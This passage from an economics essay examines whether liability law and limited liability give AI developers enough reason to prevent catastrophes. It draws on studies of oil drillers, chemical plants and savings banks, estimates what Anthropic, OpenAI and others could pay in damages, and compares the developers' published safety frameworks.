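An accident can also damage the reputation of a whole industry, so a company's rivals have a reason to demand more care from it. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear companies realized that they were "hostages of each other" and set up a body to inspect one another's plants. But they did this only after the accident, and a careless company still does not bear the losses it causes its rivals.

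Managers can lose their jobs and reputations, and sometimes go to prison. Shavell notes that the threat of prison may persuade people to take care when the threat to their assets does not, although criminal penalties are costly for society to impose. These threats deter less when the harm is rare, because managers don't stay long. Someone who runs the company for five years has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being in charge when a 1-in-10,000-year accident happens, while the cost of preventing it reduces profits every year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites extensive sociological research finding that managers often resist spending on safety when it conflicts with profits.

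Diversified shareholders have a motive for care that grows with the harm, because when the company goes bankrupt, part of the harm it cannot pay for falls on other companies in their portfolios. Suppose all its shareholders hold the whole stock market, and a quarter of the unpaid harm falls on other listed companies. A $2 trillion accident then costs them $100 billion in this company and $475 billion elsewhere. The first measure saves them $57.5 million a year, so they would want the company to take it. The second saves them $37.5 million a year, which is not enough, but they would want it too if at least a third of the unpaid harm fell on their other holdings.

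This is the most promising of the motives so far, but it relies on several assumptions. A founder with most of their wealth in one company owns little of the rest of the economy, and a startup's early investors may have much more at stake in its success than in the stock market as a whole. Diversified shareholders would also have to know about the risk and get the managers to act on it, which is difficult for people with small stakes in many companies. Share prices also do not fully reflect deaths, illness or the losses of people who own no shares.

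A global catastrophe would also harm the company's owners and staff. This gives each of them a strong motive to prevent it, but the motive is small next to the harm to everyone else. Suppose 5,000 owners and employees would each pay $1,000 a year to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed. Their combined $5 million, plus the $10 million the company itself would save, would not cover a $50 million safety measure. Managers who could spend the shareholders' money on their own safety might approve the measure anyway. But a catastrophe that bankrupts the company need not threaten its staff. A person's fear for their own life is also limited, because dying in an accident that kills a million people is no worse for that person than dying in one that kills ten.

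Most people also care about strangers. That concern has no obvious limit, but it protects the public only if the people in charge judge the danger correctly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies the unilateralist's curse argument to AI developers. If several well-meaning companies each decide alone whether a system is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release it. If five companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, the chance that at least one approves it is 41 percent.

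### Reasons to take even less care

Competition can make safety cost a company more than it costs society. If a safety test delays a product by a month and the company loses $300 million in profits to a rival, the company counts the whole loss, but for society most of it is a transfer between companies. A safety measure could therefore be well worth what it costs society and still look too expensive to a company, even one able to pay for all the harm it might do.

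*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a race of this kind is under way among AI developers. It accepts that competition encourages them to fix frequent faults, such as chatbots that make up facts, because customers notice those. Work on preventing rare catastrophes brings no such reward, and rivals can copy much of it for free. As evidence of neglect, the paper cites press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers thought safety research should have a higher priority. This evidence is suggestive at best, since researchers in many fields want some branch of their field to get more attention, and OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay. The paper also makes the less obvious point that fear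 of catastrophe can speed up a race. Executives who believe that the first company to build very powerful AI will decide humanity's future have a reason to hurry, even if they expect that a mistake would hurt them too.

Overconfidence would lead to too little care even if companies could pay for all the harm they cause. If the board believes the danger is a tenth of its true size, the first $50 million measure appears to save society $20 million instead of $200 million, so even a fully liable company would decline it. Psychologists have found that people sometimes treat very small probabilities as zero. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts that this problem will be worse in young industries that have never had a major accident and among startup founders, who tend to be more optimistic and more willing to take risks than other people.

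The paper concludes that competition and overconfidence are likely to reduce AI developers' care at least as much as their inability to pay does. Its author works for a company that insures AI risks, and the conclusion supports his case for compulsory insurance. The conclusion also depends on the size of accident he considers. He finds that the largest developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, but this doesn't show that they could pay for a $2 trillion accident.

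Expected bailouts reduce what the owners have to lose. The government may rescue a company it considers too important to fail after an accident and leave the owners with part of their equity. If they expect to keep half of it, the first $50 million measure saves them $5 million a year instead of $10 million. The government may also pay for the emergency response or offer the company cheap loans and contracts. A company can't be sure how much of this help it will get. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services but seem to have received little lasting subsidy. An accident may also make the public so angry that the government restricts the industry instead of rescuing it.

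A company close to failure has the least reason to be careful. Suppose bad investments have reduced the $100 billion company's equity to $5 billion. The first safety measure would then save its owners only $500,000 a year. They would also gain from gambles they would once have refused. A project with an even chance of gaining $20 billion or losing $30 billion loses $5 billion on average. But if it succeeds, the owners have $25 billion, and if it fails, they lose only their last $5 billion and their creditors bear the rest of the loss. The owners' average outcome is $12.5 billion, more than twice the $5 billion they have now.

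## Evidence from oil, chemicals, banking and power companies

Shavell's theory predicts that companies with little to lose take too little care and do too much dangerous work. The better studies test this by looking at what companies did when the law changed how much of the harm they had to pay for. Comparing small companies with large ones is a poor test, because they differ in many ways besides their ability to pay. A small driller, for example, may have more accidents because its staff are less experienced.

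### Small companies in hazardous trades

A manufacturer can limit its potential losses by leaving dangerous work to a small company that owns very little. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that this is most tempting when damages are large and illness appears long after exposure, since the small company then has years to shut down before claims arrive. American liability rules for such hazards became stricter in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins link this change to a substantial rise in the rate at which small corporations entered a wide range of hazardous industries.

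A count of small companies is only indirect evidence that anyone was avoiding damages. Stricter liability can also change costs and prices in ways that attract new companies, even if all of them could pay damages in full. In *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, Boomhower (2015) objects that studies of this kind compare industries, states or company sizes that may differ in other respects, such as skill.

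Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found a more mixed result when they compared toxic releases in American states that held polluters strictly liable with releases in states that did not. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that bad pollution leads a state to adopt the rule. According to Boomhower, the smallest companies were the exception. Alberini and Austin suggest that small companies may have specialized in riskier processes, but they did not find that the number of these companies had necessarily grown.

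*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) provides more direct evidence by tracking oil and gas wells as they change owners. The data come from regulators in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026). Low-value wells tend to go to low-value companies. They then produce about as much as similar wells that didn't change owners, but the new owners are less likely to plug them, and an unplugged well can pollute groundwater. The transfers therefore increase the risk to the public, but they don't prove that the sellers wanted to escape the cleanup, because a small company may simply run an old well more cheaply.

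### Texas makes drillers post bonds

The best test of the theory comes from Texas, where thousands of mostly tiny companies produce oil and gas. Between 1996 and 2002, four-fifths of them had revenue below about $1.05 million a year, and a fifth had less than $27,000. In a sample of wells in New Mexico, plugging a well and cleaning up the site cost from about $8,000 to more than $1.1 million. Plugging and cleaning up a single well could therefore cost many of the Texas companies more than they had.

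In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. Producers could deposit assets with the state or buy a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay the state, up to a fixed amount, for environmental costs that a bankrupt producer leaves behind. Insurers charged more to producers with weak finances or poor safety records.

Each producer had to comply when its yearly license came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months long before, so producers could not choose a later deadline. Average company size was also similar across renewal months. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) could therefore compare the output of bonded and unbonded producers in the same month, when both faced the same oil price. The figures below come from the *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

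| Outcome | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of producers leaving the industry in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Output of the smallest four-fifths of producers | – | down about 5% |
| Wells that departing companies left unplugged | about 16 a month | about 3 a month |
| Violations of water protection rules | – | down 22–24% |
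| Blowouts per active drilling rig | – | down 69% |

The differences by size fit the theory well. Large producers could already pay for most of the damage they were likely to do, so the bond changed little for them. Many small producers left, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Across the industry, the rule raised the share of companies leaving in a year by 5 to 7 percentage points. The share fell to 5.5 percent the following year, lower than in any of the five years before, so some companies may have left only a little sooner than they otherwise would have.

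The evidence is less clear on how much more careful the remaining companies became. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, but the small drillers with the worst records also left altogether. The fall in violations therefore reflects both better care and the departure of careless companies, and the total does not show how much each contributed. The distinction matters little to someone who lives near a well, but it matters in Shavell's model, which treats care and the amount of activity as separate decisions.

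The fall in blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, is the most striking figure in the table and the least secure. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual companies and used monthly totals for the state, so no one can check whether small producers caused the fall. He also measures it from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before the first bonds were due. The fall is 51 percent instead of 69 when compared with neighboring Louisiana over the same period. Boomhower also reviewed every other rule the Texas regulator changed in 2001 and 2002. Most were procedural, such as allowing electronic filing for drilling permits, and seem unlikely to have prevented any accidents.

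The comparison with Louisiana supports the finding about departures more firmly. The estimated effect is 7.5 percentage points, slightly above the estimate from Texas alone, so a change in the national oil market is unlikely to explain it.

### The Supreme Court protects parent companies

Texas made companies liable for more of the harm they did, but in 1998 the US Supreme Court reduced the liability of some parent companies. A 1980 federal law, usually called Superfund, makes the owners and operators of polluted sites pay to clean them up. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent had to pay for a subsidiary that could not. Some held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to do so. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent must pay only if it ran the polluting site itself or if a court pierces the corporate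 veil.

The decision reduced parent companies' exposure to liability in regions where courts had taken the broad view. These regions had about half of the plants in the government's pollution records. The decision changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that the extra protection led subsidiaries to increase their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent.

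Akey and Appel studied ground pollution, the main kind Superfund covers, using emissions data from 1994 to 2003 for plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies. They compared plants in the affected regions with plants elsewhere that had the same parent, and with plants that used the same chemicals. A parent cutting costs everywhere, or a chemical going out of use, would have affected both groups alike.

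The plants could have polluted more because they produced more or because they took less care. Output and employment did not measurably change. But plants in the affected regions became 15 to 17 percent less likely to modify their production processes to reduce pollution, for example by replacing equipment. They did not cut back on cheaper measures such as better record keeping. This is more direct evidence of reduced care than anything in the Texas data.

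The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, as the theory predicts, since limited liability protects a parent only when the subsidiary can't pay its own bills. It was also concentrated among parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. Investors seem to have understood what was at stake, because the shares of the most exposed parents gained about 1 percent more than overall market movements would imply around the time the Court heard the case.

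An effect of 5 to 9 percent is modest, but the average includes many plants that the decision should not have affected. The average Superfund cleanup costs $43 million, which many subsidiaries could afford. Companies report their own emissions, although the government audits them, and pounds of chemicals are only a rough measure of harm. Some of the increase may also be due to weaker enforcement, if the government became less willing to pursue subsidiaries close to insolvency once it could no longer reach their parents. Akey and Appel acknowledge that several other studies did not find that companies in financial trouble took more risk.

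### Owners who profit from bankruptcy

The companies in these studies neglected harm that they would not have to pay for. *Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) describes something worse, in which owners bankrupt a company on purpose because they profit from it. Its main American example is the collapse in the 1980s of the savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which were savings banks with government-insured deposits. *Long Tail Risks and Endogenous Liabilities* (Swanson and Mason, 1998) cites an estimate that the collapse cost society $140 billion.

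In Akerlof and Romer's model, V is what the thrift is really worth and M is the most that its owners can pay themselves before it fails. The owners do best by running the thrift well if M is less than V, but by taking M and letting the thrift default if M is greater. Owners who choose to default have no reason to care whether the thrift's investments are any good, as long as its accounts look healthy enough for regulators to allow the payments.

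The damage can far exceed the owners' gain. Suppose a thrift would be worth $10 million if its owner ran it honestly. Instead, he makes an investment that looks so profitable at first that he can pay himself $15 million, but that eventually loses $40 million. He is $5 million better off than if he had been honest, and the government, which has to repay the depositors, loses $45 million.

Economists had usually explained the thrift failures as gambling by owners with little left to lose. Akerlof and Romer reply that a gambler still wants the bet to pay off, and would at least check that borrowers could repay. Many thrifts kept hardly any loan records and did not verify what borrowers told them, and some did not even require an application. In 1988, the Southmark Corporation transferred a group of companies to a thrift it owned in exchange for real estate. An investment bank had valued the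 companies at $140.6 million, but by 1990 they were clearly worth less than nothing.

Cases like this show that owners could strip a thrift, but incompetent lending also leaves poor records, so nobody can tell from the records alone how many of the failures were deliberate. The circumstances were also unusual. The government kept guaranteeing deposits, whereas ordinary lenders stop lending to people who exploit them, and a rule change had allowed a single person to own a thrift. Managers of thrifts with many shareholders wanted to keep their jobs and reputations, and the worst abuses mostly happened at thrifts with few owners.

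Accident victims, unlike lenders, give a company no money for its owners to take, but the owners can still take out the company's own money if the harm appears late enough. Swanson and Mason argue that this happened at American toxic waste dumps, where an operator could rent farmland, collect fees for burying waste, and dissolve the company before anything leaked. They cite an estimate of 10,000 abandoned sites, which cost more than $100 billion to clean up.

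They expect looting where a company earns its money early, causes its harm late and can leave the industry cheaply. A company with a valuable brand, or with equipment worth little in any other business, has more reason to stay. Their example is large-scale oil production and shipping, where companies pooled their risks instead of leaving. But many of the small oil drillers in Texas abandoned their wells, so a company's size and finances evidently matter more than its industry.

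### When the bill exceeds the company

Large companies have also failed to pay in full for the harm they caused. Akey and Appel mention three chemical and mining companies that went bankrupt while the US Environmental Protection Agency was seeking cleanup costs from them. The agency claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, and recovered a fraction of each claim. The unpaid amounts fall in the part of the loss curve that a company never bears. These cases do not show that the companies polluted because they expected to go bankrupt, so studies of changes in the law are more informative than lists of disasters.

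PG&E, a Californian power company, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 while facing claims over wildfires. TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima nuclear plant, had unlimited liability under Japanese law, but it could not cover the damage from the plant's 2011 accident, and the state funded the compensation. BP could pay for the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and stayed in business.

As TEPCO's case shows, making a company's legal liability unlimited does not increase the losses it can bear before it becomes insolvent. BP had an accident even though it could pay for the damage. This is consistent with the theory, since even the best level of care leaves some risk, but BP may also have misjudged the danger.

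### From frequent harms to one without a record

Drillers leave wells unplugged every month and factories report their emissions every year, so researchers could count the harm before and after a law changed. There is no such record for AI catastrophes. If five AI developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one in any year, 200 years would pass between catastrophes on average. If a new law halved that risk, nobody could tell within a lifetime by counting catastrophes.

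The general finding that companies respond to how much they stand to lose probably applies to AI developers too. It held for drillers and chemical plants, and for both increases and reductions in legal exposure. But the size of the response doesn't carry over, because a 5 to 9 percent increase in ground pollution is almost no help in estimating how much a developer would cut its spending on preventing a catastrophe.

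Large drillers in Texas hardly reacted to the bonding rule because they could already pay for the harm they were likely to do, so their safety doesn't show that large AI developers are safe. A $100 billion developer that might do $2 trillion of harm could pay for only 5 percent of it, the same share as a driller with $50,000 facing a $1 million cleanup. Like a large driller, the developer has a brand and future profits to protect, so its owners are unlikely to strip its assets and disappear. But the motive to protect them stops growing once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company.

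As AI developers build up a record of smaller incidents, researchers will be able to study whether new laws make these less common. That record would be useful, particularly if the same precautions also prevent catastrophes. But a developer can pay for small incidents, so the theory already predicts that it will take reasonable care to avoid them. It could have an excellent record on small incidents and still spend far too little on preventing harm too large for it to pay for.

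## How much harm an AI developer could pay for

The amount of harm that would make a developer insolvent depends on the company. A $20 billion accident would bankrupt many AI start-ups, but Google could pay for it. The insolvency point therefore doesn't fall roughly where catastrophe begins for every developer, and we can't assume that the company pays for ordinary accidents while everyone else bears the catastrophes.

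### The $20 billion test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout asks whether AI developers could pay $20 billion in damages. That is roughly the largest amount of cover any company can buy. The biggest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are worth a few billion dollars each, and a company that holds several might reach $20 billion. Trout used this limit, rather than a prediction of how large an accident would be, because he wanted to stay neutral on how much harm AI might do.

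His figures date mostly from the first half of 2025. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, passed easily. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a market value in the trillions. Even if they had been unable to sell any assets, they could have paid out of income.

Most of the start-ups could not have paid for the harm. Mistral, a French developer, had revenue of about $30 million a year and a valuation of about $6 billion. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had revenue of about $100 million. The main assets of such companies are their algorithms, brands and staff. Algorithms and brands lose much of their value when a company fails, and staff can leave. California, where many of them work, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit for Microsoft after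 the board removed the chief executive. An accident could prompt employees to leave just when the victims needed the company to keep its value.

Trout was unsure whether OpenAI or Anthropic could pay for a $20 billion accident. Investors had valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but it had lost about $5 billion the year before and probably did not have $20 billion in cash. It would have had to raise the money, and investors might have preferred to sell after the accident. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, was in much the same position.

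Trout thought Elon Musk's company xAI was better placed to pay, partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion. That is a weak reason, since Musk would not have to contribute anything, and he might choose to rescue the company only if it was worth more to him than the damages. Trout's other reason was xAI's supercomputer. He valued its chips at roughly $4 billion if the company owned them, which would cover a fifth of the damages.

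Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the main problem, which goes against his own earlier work. To support this conclusion, he imagines requiring OpenAI and xAI to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He thinks their chief executives would not act much differently.

He is probably right about the chief executives, but Shavell's model predicts the same thing. If a $2 trillion accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, putting another $80 billion at stake raises the owners' expected loss by only $8 million a year. Making them bear the whole harm would raise it to $200 million a year. The thought experiment therefore doesn't show whether a company is ignoring liability or responding to it exactly as the model predicts.

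### Anthropic's cash and its creditors

Anthropic's finances have changed greatly since Trout wrote. In October 2026 it filed a registration statement, the disclosure document a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. According to the filing, as quoted by the blog thezvi, Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. The total was almost the same at the end of September.

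The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. About $79.4 billion of the proceeds were due to go to Anthropic itself, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Business partners such as Nvidia and Microsoft bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Dina's (2026) *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* reports that further sales took the total raised to $119.5 billion. Adding these sums to the September balance gives nearly $250 billion. Rounding down to $240 billion allows for fees and spending since September.

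On that figure, Anthropic could pay for Trout's $20 billion accident twelve times over. But it also has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to an amended filing of 10 November reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Earlier press totals were lower, in part because some counted only cloud computing contracts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* lists the largest suppliers as Broadcom (about $161 billion), Google and SpaceX (about $121 billion each), and Amazon (about $110 billion).

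Most of this money is for computing that Anthropic has not yet received, so it is not a debt today. While the business continues, revenue can pay for much of it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating costs were only 3 percent higher than its revenue of about $17 billion. But if the business closed, the suppliers would claim damages for broken contracts. They could reduce their losses by renting the computers to someone else, though perhaps not at a good price if the accident had frightened customers away from AI in general.

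Suppose an accident does $100 billion of harm, and Anthropic has $240 billion in cash and no other assets it can sell. If its customers stay, it can pay the victims in full. But suppose a regulator shuts the company down after the accident, and suppliers claim $300 billion, a third of what Anthropic had promised them. The victims and suppliers have claims of $400 billion on $240 billion of cash, so they collect 60 cents on the dollar, which gives the victims $60 billion. If the harm were $2 trillion, the victims would collect about $209 billion, or roughly 10 cents on the dollar.

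Even these figures overstate how much harm Anthropic could pay for, because the example leaves out its bonds. Anthropic also has an agreement to issue Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Until noteholders make that exchange, they are creditors and may compete with accident victims for the same cash.

Victims also could not count on being paid from the sale of the computers. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, relaying a Fortune report, describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and an investment firm finance a new company to buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. The new company owns the equipment. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will cover up to about $43 billion of the shortfall. The lenders thus arranged protection against Anthropic's failure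 in advance, which accident victims cannot do.

The same report puts Anthropic's liquidity at $146.6 billion in September, but this figure includes bank credit lines as well as cash and investments. Borrowing on these credit lines would help Anthropic pay victims quickly, but it would also make the banks creditors, and they might refuse to lend after an accident.

### Why market value overstates what victims could collect

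Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.6 trillion at the close of trading on 3 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report. That is more than six times the company's cash. Nearly all of the difference comes from profits that investors expect in the future, which a serious accident would threaten.

The estimate is unstable even without an accident. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's slide tests Wall Street's lofty bets on future AI profits* (2026), were trading around $80.50 within about a week. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) puts the loss over the first four trading days at almost half a trillion dollars. By 3 December the price had recovered to $121.04. The research firm Morningstar estimated a fair value of $92 a share, but its scenarios ran from $25 to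 $188, and the lowest would make the company worth about $330 billion. We can't tell from these figures what the shares would fetch after a catastrophe, but it is hard to see why they would fetch anywhere near $1.6 trillion.

Anthropic would have to sell new shares or the whole business to pay victims more than the cash it holds. Its stock market debut shows it can raise more than $100 billion when investors are optimistic. After an accident, though, the new money would go to the victims, so investors would provide it only if the surviving business was worth more than the damages still owed.

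Market value is a better guide to what the owners have to lose. The $100 billion company in the earlier example declined to spend $50 million a year to lower the yearly chance of a $2 trillion accident by 1 in 10,000. Owners with $1.6 trillion at stake would pay for that measure, because it would reduce their expected losses by $160 million a year.

The other $50 million measure, which reduced the harm to $500 billion, would save the same owners $110 million a year if Anthropic could pay the $500 billion and keep the remaining $1.1 trillion of its value. It would save them nothing if an accident of either size would drive away Anthropic's customers and destroy the business. A high share price therefore gives a company a strong reason to prevent accidents, but not necessarily to make them less severe.

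### OpenAI, SpaceX and Google

OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so less is known about its finances. Leaked audited accounts show that it had just over $50 billion in assets at the end of 2025, almost half of it in cash, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. It could have paid $20 billion then, but it would have had little cash left. It has raised more money since, but CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reports that it was on track to use up $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

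Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that in June 2026 OpenAI had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment. Accident victims would therefore have no lenders to compete with, but there would be little equipment to sell to compensate them. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation to investors projected $856 billion of spending on computing by OpenAI, up from a target of about $600 billion in February. These are projections, not contracts, so they are not comparable with the commitments in Anthropic's filing.

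Trout thought that OpenAI might be able to raise $20 billion after an accident. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that in December 2026, without an accident, the company was having trouble raising that amount. It had collected about $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the report is right, even a company valued at more than a trillion dollars may not be able to raise $20 billion when it wants to.

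Musk's xAI now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion from its stock market debut in June 2026. At the offer price SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Victims of an xAI accident could be compensated from that wealth only if SpaceX itself were liable, not just a subsidiary.

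Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon remain the developers best able to pay. Adding up their market values would overstate how much the industry could pay, because one accident could lower several of those values at once. Alphabet and Amazon each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares and expect to receive over $100 billion from it in future payments. An accident that ruined Anthropic would make them poorer too, and one that turned the public against AI could reduce the value of all these companies.

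### What the law calls a catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it the same year, used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Every developer discussed above except the smaller start-ups could pay $1 billion. Anthropic's cash is about 240 times that amount. If "catastrophe" is defined as in these laws, the largest developers would become insolvent only at losses far above the threshold for a catastrophe, and their owners would bear the full cost of many catastrophes. The assumption that a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer fits only a small company such as Imbue, which was valued at about $1 billion in 2025.

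Comparing deaths with dollars requires a value for preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation has recently used figures of more than $13 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $13 million each, 50 deaths come to $650 million, so California's two thresholds are roughly similar in size. Courts often award bereaved families much less than $13 million per death. A company could therefore cause harm greater than its own value, pay all the damages it owed, and stay in business.

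The next table converts several sizes of harm into deaths, valuing each death at $13 million. The last column assumes the company owes damages equal to the whole harm.

| Harm | Equivalent in deaths | Who could pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 77 | All the large developers, but not every start-up |
| $20 billion | 1,500 | Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and SpaceX; probably OpenAI |
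| $100 billion | 7,700 | Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon; Anthropic if its business survives |
| $1 trillion | 77,000 | Nobody from cash; the most valuable companies only if buyers still wanted them afterwards |
| $15 trillion | 1.2 million | Nobody |

The *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill cost BP more than $60 billion, which places it between the second and third rows. An AI accident of that size would be terrible, but the richest developers could pay for it, so they have much the same financial reason to prevent one as BP had to prevent the spill.

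A pandemic could do far more harm. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. At $13 million per death, that is $195 trillion. The $13 million figure is too high for most of the world because it reflects what Americans are willing to pay for safety, but even at $1 million each the deaths come to $15 trillion. If an AI system helped someone cause a pandemic like that, the developer could pay only a small part of the harm. Even if their shares kept the values given above, Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI together would be worth about $4.6 trillion.

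### Most accidents paid for, most harm unpaid

A developer that could pay for most of the accidents it might cause may still leave most of its expected harm to others. The table illustrates this with the running example, in which a low exponent a means a thick tail. It gives the share of expected harm in the missing tail for three insolvency points, which correspond to Trout's test, Anthropic's approximate cash and Anthropic's market value in early December.

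| Insolvency point | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 2.5% | 61% | 96% |
| $240 billion | 0.2% | 37% | 85% |
| $1.6 trillion | 0.03% | 18% | 60% |

With a = 2, a company that can pay $20 billion already bears the cost of nearly all the harm it should expect to do, and Trout's test is a good one. With a = 0.5, a company with $240 billion could pay in full in about 94 percent of the years in which it did any harm. But 85 percent of the expected harm would still go unpaid, because most of the harm occurs in the other 6 percent.

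## What AI developers' stated risk tolerance measures

Several leading AI developers publish frameworks that describe the dangers they watch for and the safeguards each one requires. These frameworks cover deaths and damage to the public, including harm far larger than any developer could pay for. They therefore avoid the mistake of basing standards on the company's own possible losses, which would give it no reason to tighten them beyond the point of insolvency. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not state the highest probability of such harm to the public that they would accept, so outsiders cannot check whether a developer's risk is within its tolerance.

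### Whose harm the frameworks count

Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, covers catastrophic risks such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". One of its thresholds concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. By the lower of the earlier estimates, Covid-19 did $15 trillion of harm, more than nine times the value of Anthropic's shares in early December.

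OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The economic threshold is much higher than the threshold for deaths if each death is valued at $13 million. At that value, 2,000 deaths come to $26 billion, about an eighth of $200 billion. But even $26 billion is half of the assets OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so the framework deals mostly with harm that the company would struggle to pay for. The 2023 draft, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, explicitly included existential risk. The current definition doesn't mention existential risk but still covers it, because it has no upper limit.

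OpenAI has a second framework with a much lower threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) also addresses severe harm to the public. The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, likewise covers "systemic" risks, including those to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

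### Capability as a stand-in for risk

Most of the frameworks' thresholds describe what a model can do, although the frameworks are about harm. In biology, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It rates a model "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human help. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified the safeguards for Critical models.

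The standard therefore tightens as the potential harm grows. OpenAI thinks the new biological threats in its Critical category could kill millions of people. But the stricter standard requires more safeguards without setting a figure for how much less likely the harm must become. There are also only two levels, so a weapon that might kill 5 million people and one that might kill 5 billion fall into the same category.

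In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI placed a model in the Critical category for the first time. It judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This judgment is about the model's skill, but the yearly chance of a disastrous cyberattack also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to do harm, and how well the safeguards stop them.

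Google DeepMind defines several of its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, partly by the additional expected harm that the capability could cause. Expected harm takes probability into account, but the company gives no figure for it.

The EU Code comes closest to requiring a statement of risk tolerance. Signatories must explain and justify how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and they may not go ahead if it isn't. They must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, though they may do so in words rather than numbers. But signatories set their own criteria, and the Code calls for risk tiers defined by model capabilities, with risk estimates optional.

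Under its second framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over a model, and considers both when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. To leave a safety margin, it treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. The framework's tiers describe capabilities and don't state what probability of harm OpenAI would accept.

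| Framework | Harm it covers | What its thresholds measure | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Existential threats, destabilization of global systems | Capability and how people use the model | Regular reports on overall risk, no figure required |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Capability | No accepted probability |
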